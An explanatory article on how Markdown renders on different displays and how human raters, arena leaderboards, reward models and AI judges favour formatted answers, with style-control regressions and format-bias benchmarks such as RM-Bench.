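# Where AI answers are rated and where they are read: display differences and the reward for heavy formatting

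## Markdown, displays and learned rewards

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often write their answers in Markdown, which marks headings, bold text, lists, tables and code with ordinary characters such as `#`, `**` and `-`. Some software renders these marks, meaning it converts them into visible formatting, and some shows the marks themselves. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and those people mostly see rendered answers. But chatbots' answers also appear on phones, in terminals and messaging apps, and through loudspeakers, where the same marks can help less or get in the way.

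### One answer on five displays

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to boil an egg, and the model produces this:

```
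## Boiling eggs

Put the eggs in **once the water boils** and move
them to **cold water** when the time is up.

- Lower them in with a spoon
- Keep the water at a simmer
- Peel them under a running tap

| Yolk | Minutes |
|------|---------|
| Soft | 6       |
| Hard | 11      |
```

On a desktop web page, a program turns the string into HTML, the markup language of web pages, and the browser displays the result. The line with two hash signs becomes a large heading. The double asterisks disappear and the words between them become bold, the hyphens turn into bullets, and the rows of vertical bars become a small table. *MDEval* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well models use Markdown, attributes chatbots' habit of writing this way to its effect on the web page, where headings and bold text make a long answer easier to take in.

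A phone app can run the same conversion, but on a much narrower screen. The egg table still fits because it has only two narrow columns. A table with five columns of sentences would have to wrap into tall, thin cells or run off the side of the screen. Each heading also takes up a larger share of the screen.

A terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, often has no renderer, so the reader sees the string as it appears above, including the hash signs. It is still legible. The table lines up only because the string has extra spaces after the numbers and a terminal gives every character the same width.

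Messaging apps often have their own limited markup. If an app uses single asterisks for bold and has no headings or tables, Markdown's hash signs and vertical bars appear as plain characters, and table columns no longer line up in the app's ordinary typeface. Words in double asterisks might appear bold with a stray asterisk at each end, or not bold at all, depending on how the app treats the extra pair.

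Markdown also causes problems when an answer is read aloud. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes a "standard" voice mode in which a separate text-to-speech system converts the model's written answer into sound. Such a system can pronounce the formatting marks ("hash hash boiling eggs") or skip them. Skipping them makes the answer easier to listen to, but a table of boiling times then comes out as "yolk minutes soft six hard eleven", and the listener has to work out which number goes with which egg.

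The string, which was the same in all five cases, is the answer's raw source. The web page, phone, terminal, messaging app and synthesiser are display surfaces.

### Markdown and CommonMark

John Gruber, with help from Aaron Swartz, released Markdown in 2004 as a description of the syntax and a script for converting it to HTML. The conventions came from email and Usenet posts (MacFarlane, 2024, *CommonMark Spec*), and Gruber mainly wanted a Markdown document to be publishable as plain text without looking marked up. So an unrendered answer can still be easy to read if it is a short document with one heading and one list, but not if it has a bold phrase in every line and a table of long cells.

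MacFarlane lists fourteen questions that Gruber's description of Markdown does not answer, including how far a writer must indent a nested list and whether a heading needs a blank line above it. Programmers settled these questions differently in dozens of implementations, so the same document can look right on GitHub and wrong after another tool has converted it. The writer gets no warning because nothing in Markdown counts as a syntax error.

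CommonMark is an attempt to remove the ambiguity. A group of developers, including some from GitHub, Reddit and Stack Overflow, started it in 2014, and its website now lists all three companies as adopters. The specification pairs examples of Markdown with the HTML they should produce, and anyone writing a parser can run these pairs as tests. Under its rules, one to six hash signs open a heading only if a space, a tab or the end of the line follows, so `#hashtag` stays ordinary text. A parser can first find the blocks (paragraphs, headings, lists) and then look inside them for bold text and links.

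Tables are an extension to CommonMark. A renderer that implemented only the CommonMark specification would display the egg answer's heading, bold text and bullets correctly, but would run the table together into one paragraph of words, dashes and vertical bars.

A specification also cannot determine what happens to the string after the model has written it. Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, note that chat screens, AI agents and programs that extract code all take in Markdown output, and that a faulty answer may look plausible on a lenient chat screen but break a stricter program. In its 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI told models to use Markdown, with an extension for mathematics, unless someone specified otherwise. It acknowledged in the same document that when an outside developer's application calls the model, the model has no information about how its output relates to what an end user sees.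 That default is specific to the 2025 version. OpenAI introduced a new version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that it drops most of the style rules.

### From a preference to a reward

A model's formatting comes partly from written rules and partly from training, much of which uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three stages. Developers first train a model on sample questions and answers until it responds like an assistant. They then collect comparisons between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its own answers score higher. This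 process also teaches style. Lambert's example of a "richer" answer, some advice on sleeping better, has headings, a numbered list and bullets.

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair has two answers to one prompt and a label for the one the rater preferred. Raters sometimes rank more than two answers at a time. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, they ranked between four and nine, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

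A label records which answer won, without recording why or by how much. To get from many such labels to a score, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. In the form that *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives, with A and B for the two answers:

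P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Adding 100 to every score would not change these probabilities, so a reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

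The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Its input is the prompt and one answer, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The asterisks and hash signs are among the tokens. For each preference pair, the training procedure computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the label:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

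Training then changes the reward model's weights slightly to reduce the loss. When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. When the chosen answer leads by 2, the loss is 0.13 and there is little to correct. When it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes its score up relative to the other answer's about seven times as strongly as when it leads by 2.

Because the formula subtracts one answer's score from the other's, a reward model can lower its loss only by scoring the two answers differently, and it can base that only on something that differs between them. If a rater compares the egg answer with a plain paragraph that has the same instructions and cooking times, and picks the formatted one, almost the only difference between the two strings is the formatting marks. Training therefore raises the score of the string that has them. In real pairs the content differs too, so the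 credit is spread over everything that tends to go with winning. If formatted answers also happen to be more thorough, the model can credit the marks for preferences that the content caused.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, report that reward models agree with people roughly 60 to 75% of the time in the studies they cite. At that level of agreement, a reward model could be wrong in a consistent direction without anyone noticing from its overall accuracy.

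Developers can also prompt an ordinary language model, instead of a trained scorer, to score an answer or compare two. A language model used this way is called an AI judge. Its verdicts can replace human labels in training data and benchmarks, which appeals to developers mostly because it costs less.

Three methods put these scores or labels to work:

- Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model that wrote them.
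- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, with the aim, as *Preference Packing* (2026) puts it in outline, of making the preferred answer more probable and the other one less so.
- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning method behind InstructGPT, scores answers that the model has just written and shifts its weights towards the high scorers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

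DPO leaves no separate reward model to inspect, but a taste for formatting in the labels reaches the trained model all the same.

### The missing display field

Answers can therefore appear in three settings. The rater sees an answer on whatever screen the labelling tool provides. The reward model or AI judge receives its raw source. The user sees a new answer, from the trained model, on a display that may resemble neither the rater's screen nor the raw source.

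In 2023, Lambert and colleagues noted that developers collect preferences through a variety of graphical interfaces and that the visual display of a choice influences what people choose. They urged developers to consider how a user's encounter with the model may differ from the setting in which the raters worked, and they asked how anyone could measure the effect of an interface in the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the standard dataset as a list of triples, each with a query, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Nobody can measure the interface's effect from such a dataset, because it doesn't record how the answers were displayed.

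Even research about Markdown can fail to record whether raters saw rendered or raw text. To test their benchmark against human opinion, Chen and colleagues built a website that showed people two rendered answers, with a button for switching to the raw source. The comparison record they describe includes the task, the two models and the result (win, loss or tie), but not which view was open when the person decided. They used the dataset to check a metric, not to train a reward model, but with the view recorded it would have been unusually well suited to testing whether people choose differently when they see the Markdown marks.

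The omission matters if people prefer different formatting on different displays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers of a rendered page prefer the formatted egg answer to the plain one 70% of the time, while readers at a terminal prefer it 30% of the time. If all the raters work on rendered pages, the gap in scores that best fits their labels is log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of the formatted version. The reward model then applies the same gap to answers that will be read at a terminal, where the formatted version should score about 0.85 lower than the plain one.

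Mixing the raters does not fix this. If half of them see rendered pages and half see raw source, the pooled labels favor the formatted answer 50% of the time, and the best-fitting score gap is zero, which is wrong for both groups of readers. More labels from the same mix would only make that estimate more precise. The score depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it cannot differ between the two displays unless the prompt indicates which one is in use.

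If formatting earns reward on one display but makes answers worse for readers on another, a reward model with no information about the display learns the raters' average preference on their own screens. A deployed chatbot's behavior is harder to predict because its instructions may specify the display, and PPO's penalty may keep it close to how it wrote before raters saw its answers. Finding out how much of the raters' preference remains, and how much it harms readers on other displays, requires measurements at each step from the raters' screens to the readers'.

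## What human raters see and how it affects their votes

Websites where people compare chatbot answers have collected hundreds of thousands of votes, and where researchers have analysed those votes for style, formatted answers tend to win. Researchers have published much less about what the voters' screens looked like, and they haven't established whether people vote for the formatting or for something that usually comes with it.

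### The screens behind the votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website whose leaderboard many people cite as a measure of model quality. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes its main page, where a visitor types a prompt, reads two answers side by side labeled "Model A" and "Model B", and then picks a winner, declares a tie or rejects both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't affect the result, but the site's layout still can.

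*Does style matter?* (2024), an analysis by LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran Chatbot Arena, treats Markdown as a part of style that affects votes. This suggests that the page rendered Markdown, but the analysis doesn't describe the display. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper about the platform, says that the data come mainly from an online chat interface and that most users are probably hobbyists and researchers. When the site relaunched in May 2025, LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, listed "mobile optimization" among the improvements. Some votes therefore probably come from phones, though the announcement doesn't give the share.

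Scale AI, a company that supplies human-labelled data, runs its own leaderboard. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the chat interface displays Markdown as rich text, so voters see formatted answers. Scale breaks its voters down by continent, education, age and language, but not by device.

The French government runs an arena called Compar:IA. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) describe bold text, headings and code blocks as visually apparent to the arena's voters, which again implies that the formatting is rendered. They reconstructed the text each person had in view when voting, because 11.2% of the conversations continued after the vote. Their analysis has no variable for device or screen width.

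Paid and volunteer raters also work under written instructions, which can encourage or discourage attention to formatting. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), a volunteer-built dataset, told raters to penalise replies that were hard to read because they lacked formatting. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) asked annotators to focus on substance, and a language model that classified their written justifications found stylistic factors in only 5.9% of them. The guidance may have worked, but the classification had a separate category for clarity, and an annotator who found an answer easier to follow because of its bullets could easily have written that it was clearer. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), explicitly treated one aspect of presentation as part of quality by asking annotators of code to check whether the comments made it readable.

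### Style control

Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use, except that the hidden score belongs to a model instead of an answer. This score, written β, is the model's strength, and a logistic regression estimates it from all the votes together. If a model wins partly because it writes long answers full of bullets, the regression has nowhere to put that advantage except in β. In August 2024 LMSYS gave it somewhere else to go:

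P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z terms measure how the two answers differ in length, headings, lists and bold text, and each γ is the weight that best fits the votes. Each z starts as a relative difference:

(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

This comes to about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. LMSYS then standardised the values so that one unit of z is one standard deviation and the weights are comparable. β then estimates how a model would do against a rival whose answers had the same length and amount of formatting.

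In April 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emojis and the answer's tone, which another language model classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The weights for length and Markdown hardly moved:

| Feature | 2024, Markdown only | 2024, Markdown and length | 2025, with emojis and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | not included | 0.249 | 0.2381 |
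| Headings | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.0290 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.0201 |
| Bold | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.0135 |

With the 2024 weights, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer than that of an equally strong model wins about 56% of the time instead of 50%. The same lead in lists gives a win rate of just under 51%. The 2025 weight for emojis was −0.0039, which is practically zero, while tone mattered about as much as headings.

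Length has the largest weight partly because it correlates with both formatting and content. Long answers tend to have more headings, bullets and bold phrases, so a regression that omits length overstates the effect of these Markdown features. Their weights add up to 0.211 without length and 0.074 with it. The weight of length changes much less when the Markdown features are added, falling from 0.267 to 0.249. A longer answer may also cover more cases or explain its reasoning, and votes for that extra content add to the length weight.

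The relative difference may also understate formatting. If one answer has no headings, the formula gives 1 whether the other has one heading or twenty. The regression therefore can't tell light formatting from heavy formatting when the rival answer is plain. Neither version has a feature for tables, which are often the hardest part of an answer to read on a narrow screen or in a terminal.

Small weights can still change a ranking when models differ a lot in style. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, and to 10th when it controlled for both length and Markdown. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th. Compar:IA turns style control on by default. On July 27, 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 ranked 47th there without style control and first with it.

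### Bold text in French votes

The French data are the largest recent test of whether Arena's pattern holds elsewhere. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,113 votes on 116 models with the same kind of regression, but they used the plain difference between the two answers instead of the relative one, so a lead of twenty headings counts for more than a lead of one. Their numbers therefore can't be compared directly with Arena's. Bold text was the strongest formatting feature. When it was the only style feature in the regression, an answer that led by one standard deviation had 27.0% higher odds of winning. With headings, lists, emojis and code blocks also in the regression, the figure was 19.0%. On the slightly smaller set of votes for which they had every measurement, it fell from 20.4% to 11.0% when they added length and several measures of language.

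An 11% rise in the odds takes a model from winning half its comparisons to winning about 52.6%. Length, at 8.3%, ended up behind bold text, but this probably doesn't contradict the Arena result. Length had the largest coefficient when the researchers first added it to the formatting features. That coefficient shrank only when they added the language measures, some of which automatically rise or fall as an answer gets longer.

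Much of the raw pattern arises because models that format heavily also win for other reasons. A simple count of how often the bolder answer wins mixes those reasons with the effect of the bold text itself. Without model strengths in the regression, the figure for bold was 29.1% instead of 11.0%.

Even the smaller figure is only a correlation, and so are Arena's weights. The β terms absorb whatever is constant about a model, but a model's formatting varies between answers. It might use headings when an answer covers several points and a short paragraph when there is little useful content. If so, part of the weight on headings reflects the extra content. LMSYS gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. In 2024 it hoped to run trials that randomised how answers looked. The 2025 analysis was also observational, and in September 2026 Zilinskas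 and colleagues were still asking for such an experiment.

The 2025 workshop paper *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* tried to separate style from content by keeping only pairs of answers with similar meaning, as judged by a numerical comparison of the texts. In two of its three datasets, answers that scored higher on a feature called information presentation had 16.0% and 23.7% higher odds of winning. In the third, the feature had no significant effect. Answers with similar meaning can still differ in accuracy or organisation.

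### Plain-text models on a rendered page

Scale AI's leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, unintentionally came closer to testing the display. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) explains that the votes come from Scale's paid contributors, who get free access to leading models through an app called Playground and use it for everyday work. The app occasionally asks them to compare two answers, and they can decline. One answer comes from the model they were already using and the other from a rival. Both appear at the same time, word by word, with the models' names hidden.

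Scale AI ranked the models with a regression much like Arena's, controlling for differences in length, loading time and number of Markdown elements. It counted those elements in the parse tree, the structure a program builds from the string before displaying it, so the count is close to the formatting a renderer would display. Voters preferred longer answers, more formatting and, oddly, slower loading, which Scale guesses they took as a sign of careful thought. Without controls for the other differences, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

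Two of the thirteen models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, did not consistently use Markdown when Scale called them through OpenAI's API. Scale used their answers as they came rather than adding an instruction to use Markdown, so voters often saw plain text from these models next to a rival's headings and bullets.

Without style control, o3 ranked 9th and o4-mini 12th. Controlling for Markdown alone lifted o3 to 5th and raised o4-mini's score, but not its rank. Scale's ranks count only the rivals that are clearly ahead, so a model can gain points without gaining a place. With all the controls applied, o3 was still 9th. On their own, the controls for loading time and length lowered it to 11th and 10th, respectively, so they worked against the gain from Markdown.

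Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* post about GPT-5 gave a larger ranking in November 2025, in which o3 was 17th without style control and 11th with it. Scale applied all the controls at once and the post doesn't discuss Markdown, so any of the controls could have caused the six-place difference.

The September result suggests a display effect because Scale's page turned the rivals' asterisks into bold text but left o3's plain paragraphs unchanged. In a terminal with no renderer, the asterisks would have stayed visible and the plain answers would have looked tidier. If o3 lost votes on Scale's page because of its plain text, there is no particular reason to expect the same loss in a terminal.

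But Scale never compared two versions of the same answer, and o3 differs from its rivals in many ways besides formatting. A model that leaves out headings may also write more densely or explain less. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and voters may dislike something else about how such models write. In the November post, GPT-5 ranked lower at high reasoning effort than at low effort, with or without style control, which gives this explanation some support. Scale described the missing Markdown as a potential confounder and planned to investigate it further.

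I expect at least part of o3's gain to be real, since it fits the general preference for formatting that Scale found across all its models. We can't tell from the leaderboard how large that part is.

 

### A change of interface

*A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), a Google study, provides direct evidence that raters' judgments can shift with the tool they use. Six trained annotators with at least six months' experience judging summaries worked on 500 documents in each of two interfaces, with three judgments per document. On the old interface, they picked the best of five summaries. On the new one, which the researchers had designed with them to make the text more readable, they could click a word to highlight it everywhere it appeared, and they ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked.

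Agreement fell from an average kappa of 0.59 on the old interface to 0.46 on the new one, then recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations as people got used to the tool. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

The pilot can't show that the layout caused the drop, because the task changed at the same time from picking one summary to ranking several, which is harder. The annotators also had months of practice on the old interface and none on the new one. The study didn't involve Markdown, and it measured how often people agreed, not whether a new layout makes them favour a different kind of text.

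Raters' own accounts of what they find useful may be unreliable. All six annotators said in written feedback that highlighting was useful, but one never used it, and another accounted for 509 of the 1,836 highlighted words. The researchers suspected that employees might feel obliged to praise a new tool. The 5.9% figure from *HelpSteer2-Preference* also rests on what annotators wrote, which is another reason to be cautious about it.

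Gooding and colleagues also pointed out that two influential papers on learning from human feedback, Stiennon et al. (2020) and Bai et al. (2022), include pictures of their interfaces but barely discuss the design.

### When the raters are right

Voters who prefer formatted answers are not necessarily making a mistake. Someone who asks for advice and gets a long answer has to find the important parts, and bold text and headings can make that faster. When they do, a voter who picks the formatted answer is right that it was the better one to read on the page where they voted.

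Research on teaching materials supports this. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues, which covered 103 studies and 12,201 participants. Learners remembered more, applied it better and reported less mental effort when the material had headings, emphasis and similar signals. Choosing between two chatbot answers is different from studying, so the result applies only loosely, but it suggests that not all formatting is decoration.

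The French votes also seem to depend somewhat on whether the formatting suits the request. Code blocks went with better odds of winning on coding requests (13.1% per standard deviation) and worse odds on writing requests (−6.1%). Bold text helped most with advice and summaries, and showed no clear benefit in translations, where there is usually nothing to emphasise. Voters who simply liked formatting would have less reason to distinguish between requests in this way. However, the researchers sorted the requests with rough keyword rules and call the breakdown exploratory.

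Zilinskas and colleagues compared an arena's ranking with seven benchmarks of ability, before and after controlling for formatting. If formatting only misled people, the control should have brought the ranking closer to the benchmarks, but the correlation fell slightly on all seven. None of the differences was statistically clear, and each comparison covered only 10 to 38 models. Benchmarks of mathematics or coding also don't measure how easy an answer is to read, so this is weak evidence for either side.

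The strongest hint of a superficial effect comes from comparing shorter and longer conversations. Controlling for the other features, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% after two or more. The figure for varied vocabulary, which a voter can notice only by reading, fell much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Perhaps people rely on appearance when they have little other information. But voters chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or habits.

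When an answer will be read on a different display from the one the rater used, the reason for the vote matters more than whether it was justified. An answer that won because its steps were in a sensible order keeps that advantage in a terminal, but one that won because bold text drew the rater's eye to the key sentence keeps it only if the bold is rendered. Even when votes of the second kind are sound, a reward model trained on them can overrate bold text in answers meant for a terminal.

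### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared raters who saw answers with the formatting rendered with raters who saw the same answers as raw Markdown. None of the leaderboard analyses above compares votes from phones with votes from desktops. These gaps matter because the style-control weights reflect how answers looked on the voters' screens. If voters saw raw Markdown, the weight on bold text could be smaller, or negative.

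A simple experiment could test whether rendering affects how raters judge formatting. Researchers could take a set of formatted answers, make a plain version of each with the same words in the same order, and ask people to choose between the two. Half the raters would see rendered pages and half would see raw source. If both groups preferred the formatted version equally often, its advantage would have to come from something that remains without rendering, such as line breaks between items. If raters preferred it only on rendered pages, the advantage would come from the rendering.

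Studying the effect of phones would take less work. An arena could record the width of each voter's screen and let the formatting weights differ between narrow and wide screens, as Zilinskas and colleagues did for short and long conversations. The comparison would still be observational, since people probably ask different questions on their phones, but randomly varying the formatting within each group would solve that problem.

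## What reward models and AI judges read

Human raters mostly see rendered answers, but a reward model or AI judge that takes only text always receives the raw source. Researchers have run better-controlled tests of Markdown preference on these models than on people, because they can easily give a model the same answer with and without Markdown.

### A string without a screen

Suppose a judge has to score two lines from an answer about eggs:

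```
**Soft yolk:** 6 minutes
**Hard yolk:** 11 minutes
```

Software splits the string into tokens, perhaps `**`, `Soft`, ` yolk` and `:**`, with another for the line break, though the exact split depends on the model. The judge receives the tokens as numbers, with no information about the user's display, such as font, line width or scroll position, unless the prompt mentions it.

Rendering can change these two lines in ways that are easy to miss in the source. In CommonMark, a single line break doesn't end a paragraph, so many renderers would put both cooking times on one line. Deleting the space before the 6 leaves the closing asterisks between a colon and a digit. CommonMark doesn't accept them there as the end of bold text, so the reader sees four asterisks around "Soft yolk:".

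A language model may have learned these rules from the Markdown in its training text, but it can score an answer without applying them. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the internal features of reward models that respond to Markdown lie mostly in the first few layers, which handle surface patterns in text. This suggests that the models are more likely reacting to the Markdown symbols themselves than working out how the page would look.

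### Removing one pattern at a time

Format bias is a difference in score between answers with the same content and different formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured it using pairs of chatbot answers. For each pattern, such as bold text, they collected 200 answers that contained it and made a copy of each without it. They then asked seven models to choose between the two versions. A judge with no format bias would pick the version with the pattern about half the time, counting a tie as half a win.

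| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo also chose the version with a web link in 87.25% of pairs. The six smaller open models agreed much less with one another. Nearly all of them favoured bold text, but FsfairX rejected emojis about as consistently as GPT-4 Turbo chose them, and ArmoRM showed almost no preference for or against lists. All seven models are now old, so the table shows how far judges could differ in 2024 but is weak evidence about any judge in use today.

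Zhang and colleagues also counted patterns in existing preference data. Both GPT-4's labels and people's votes favoured longer answers, bold text and lists, though the preference was usually stronger in GPT-4's labels. GPT-4's labels also favoured emojis and links, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that people's votes did not. GPT-4 and people differed only slightly on links. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares models' answers, 1.58% of the preferred answers had a link and 1.32% of the rejected ones did. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the figures were 1.20% and 1.08%. That is a difference of about 60 answers, which could easily be chance. These counts also don't separate the effect of a pattern from the quality of the models that tend to use it.

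More recent votes suggest that people don't always dislike emojis. Chatbot Arena's weight for them was practically zero in 2025, but Zilinskas and colleagues found a small positive association in the French data, with about 3.7% higher odds of winning per standard deviation in one version of their regression. That is still much weaker than a preference for the emoji version in 87% of otherwise identical pairs.

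### Judges from 2025

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) is a newer test of five judges that were in wide use in the spring of 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, so any preference for the first answer would cancel out. The score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, and ranges from −1 to +1. A score of +0.76 corresponds to a win rate of 88% on the scale that Zhang and colleagues used.

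| Judge | All topics | Mathematics | Coding | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.15 | −0.45 |

Each topic has only ten pairs, but the differences between topics are large. Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown every time in mathematics but had no overall preference in creative writing, where headings and bullets usually have less to organise. A judge that simply rewarded Markdown symbols would have preferred Markdown in both. GPT-4o's score of +0.10 is far lower than would be expected from GPT-4 Turbo's results, although the two tests used different answers and different kinds of formatting.

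Soumik and one other person then chose between the versions in 30 of the pairs. They picked Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time, and four other judges picked it between 73% and 97% of the time. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, and with 60 verdicts in total, the true rate for readers like them could plausibly be between the mid-forties and the high sixties. That uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between the people and the judges that picked Markdown most often, but it could explain the gap between the people and the judge at 73%.

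The two people saw rendered headings, bullets and bold text. Soumik says the judges saw exactly the same thing, but the experiment has no step that turns answers into images, so the judges read hash signs and asterisks. Because both the reader and the display differed, the comparison can show that the judges favoured Markdown more than these two people did, but not why.

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) tested an even smaller change. Judges were asked which was more faithful, a factual answer or the same answer with a hyphen and a space in front, which Markdown turns into a bullet. The correct verdict was that they were equal. The paper reports that the measured preference depends on the length of the text after the bullet. If so, a single figure for a judge's format bias partly reflects which answers the test used. The plain version also always came first,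 so a preference for either position could be mistaken for a preference about bullets.

### When people want the list too

A judge that scores structured answers higher may simply be matching human preferences. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features of chatbot prose, including structure, mainly lists. They had GPT-4o answer 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena, rewrite each answer to be more structured, and then rewrite the result to remove the structure. They compared the two rewrites with each other because a rewriter also polishes wording and fixes small slips. If they had used the original answer as the plain version, only the structured version would have had those improvements.

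Three paid raters judged each pair, and the majority decided. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, so that rate alone doesn't show a strong bias. The models disagreed with the human majority on roughly 13 to 15% of the pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features. For vague answers and answers full of jargon, they disagreed more than half the time.

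Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two judges who each picked the structured answer 89.5% of the time, independently and at random, would disagree on only 19% of the pairs. So the result shows that people and reward models favor structure to a similar degree, but it is weaker evidence that they identify the same few cases in which a list is a bad idea.

Bharadwaj and colleagues later trained the reward models on examples in which the answer with added structure lost. The models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. With 100 pairs, the rise could be chance, but we would expect a rise if the models' original preference for structure was mostly sound.

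The pairs may be flawed. The paper's printed instruction for taking the structure back out is identical to its instruction for removing flattery. This may be a copying error in the appendix. If GPT-4o did receive that instruction, some of the "plain" answers kept their structure, and the comparison is less reliable than it appears.

It's also unclear how much of this concerns Markdown. The paper's example of a structured answer is a single sentence containing "1)", "2)" and "3)", which looks the same in a terminal as on a web page. Its description of the rating task covers pay, screening and instructions, but not whether the page rendered Markdown. If people liked how a list orders the content, their preference should hold on any display that shows text, but it may not if they liked the bullets and white space.

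### Wrong answers in better formatting

These tests ask which of two equally good answers a judge prefers. In training, a bias does most damage when it outweighs a real difference in quality. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built a benchmark for that case. Each of its 1,327 prompts, on chat, code, mathematics and safety, comes with a right and a wrong answer, both in three styles: a concise version, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one in Markdown. The reward model has to score the right answer higher in all nine combinations:

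| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Hard cells, the wrong answer has the style that reward models usually rate higher. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average in 2024, was 89.0% accurate on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, where guessing would give 50%. On Hard mathematics its accuracy was 28.4%, so it rated the wrong answer higher more than twice as often as the right one.

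An example from the paper helps explain how a modest preference for style can do this. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it false. A longer version of the false sentence got 4.66. The extra words raised the score by only 0.19, but the error had lowered it by only 0.01. A judge with the same preference for long answers could still rank these correctly if it were better at spotting mistakes. A low Hard score can therefore come from weak judgment of content as well as from a strong preference for style, and the drop from Easy to Hard is a better guide to the style preference.

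The Hard score, too, depends on length as well as Markdown. Two of its three cells compare a concise answer with a detailed one. In the third, both answers are detailed and only one has Markdown, but their lengths still differ. GPT-4o made the plain versions by removing the formatting, and was told not to change the content. In the safety questions, the right answers shrank from an average of 385 tokens to 172. Markdown symbols are unlikely to account for more than half the tokens, so GPT-4o probably cut some of the text. In the coding questions, the average fell only from 664 to 628, so the comparison is fairer.

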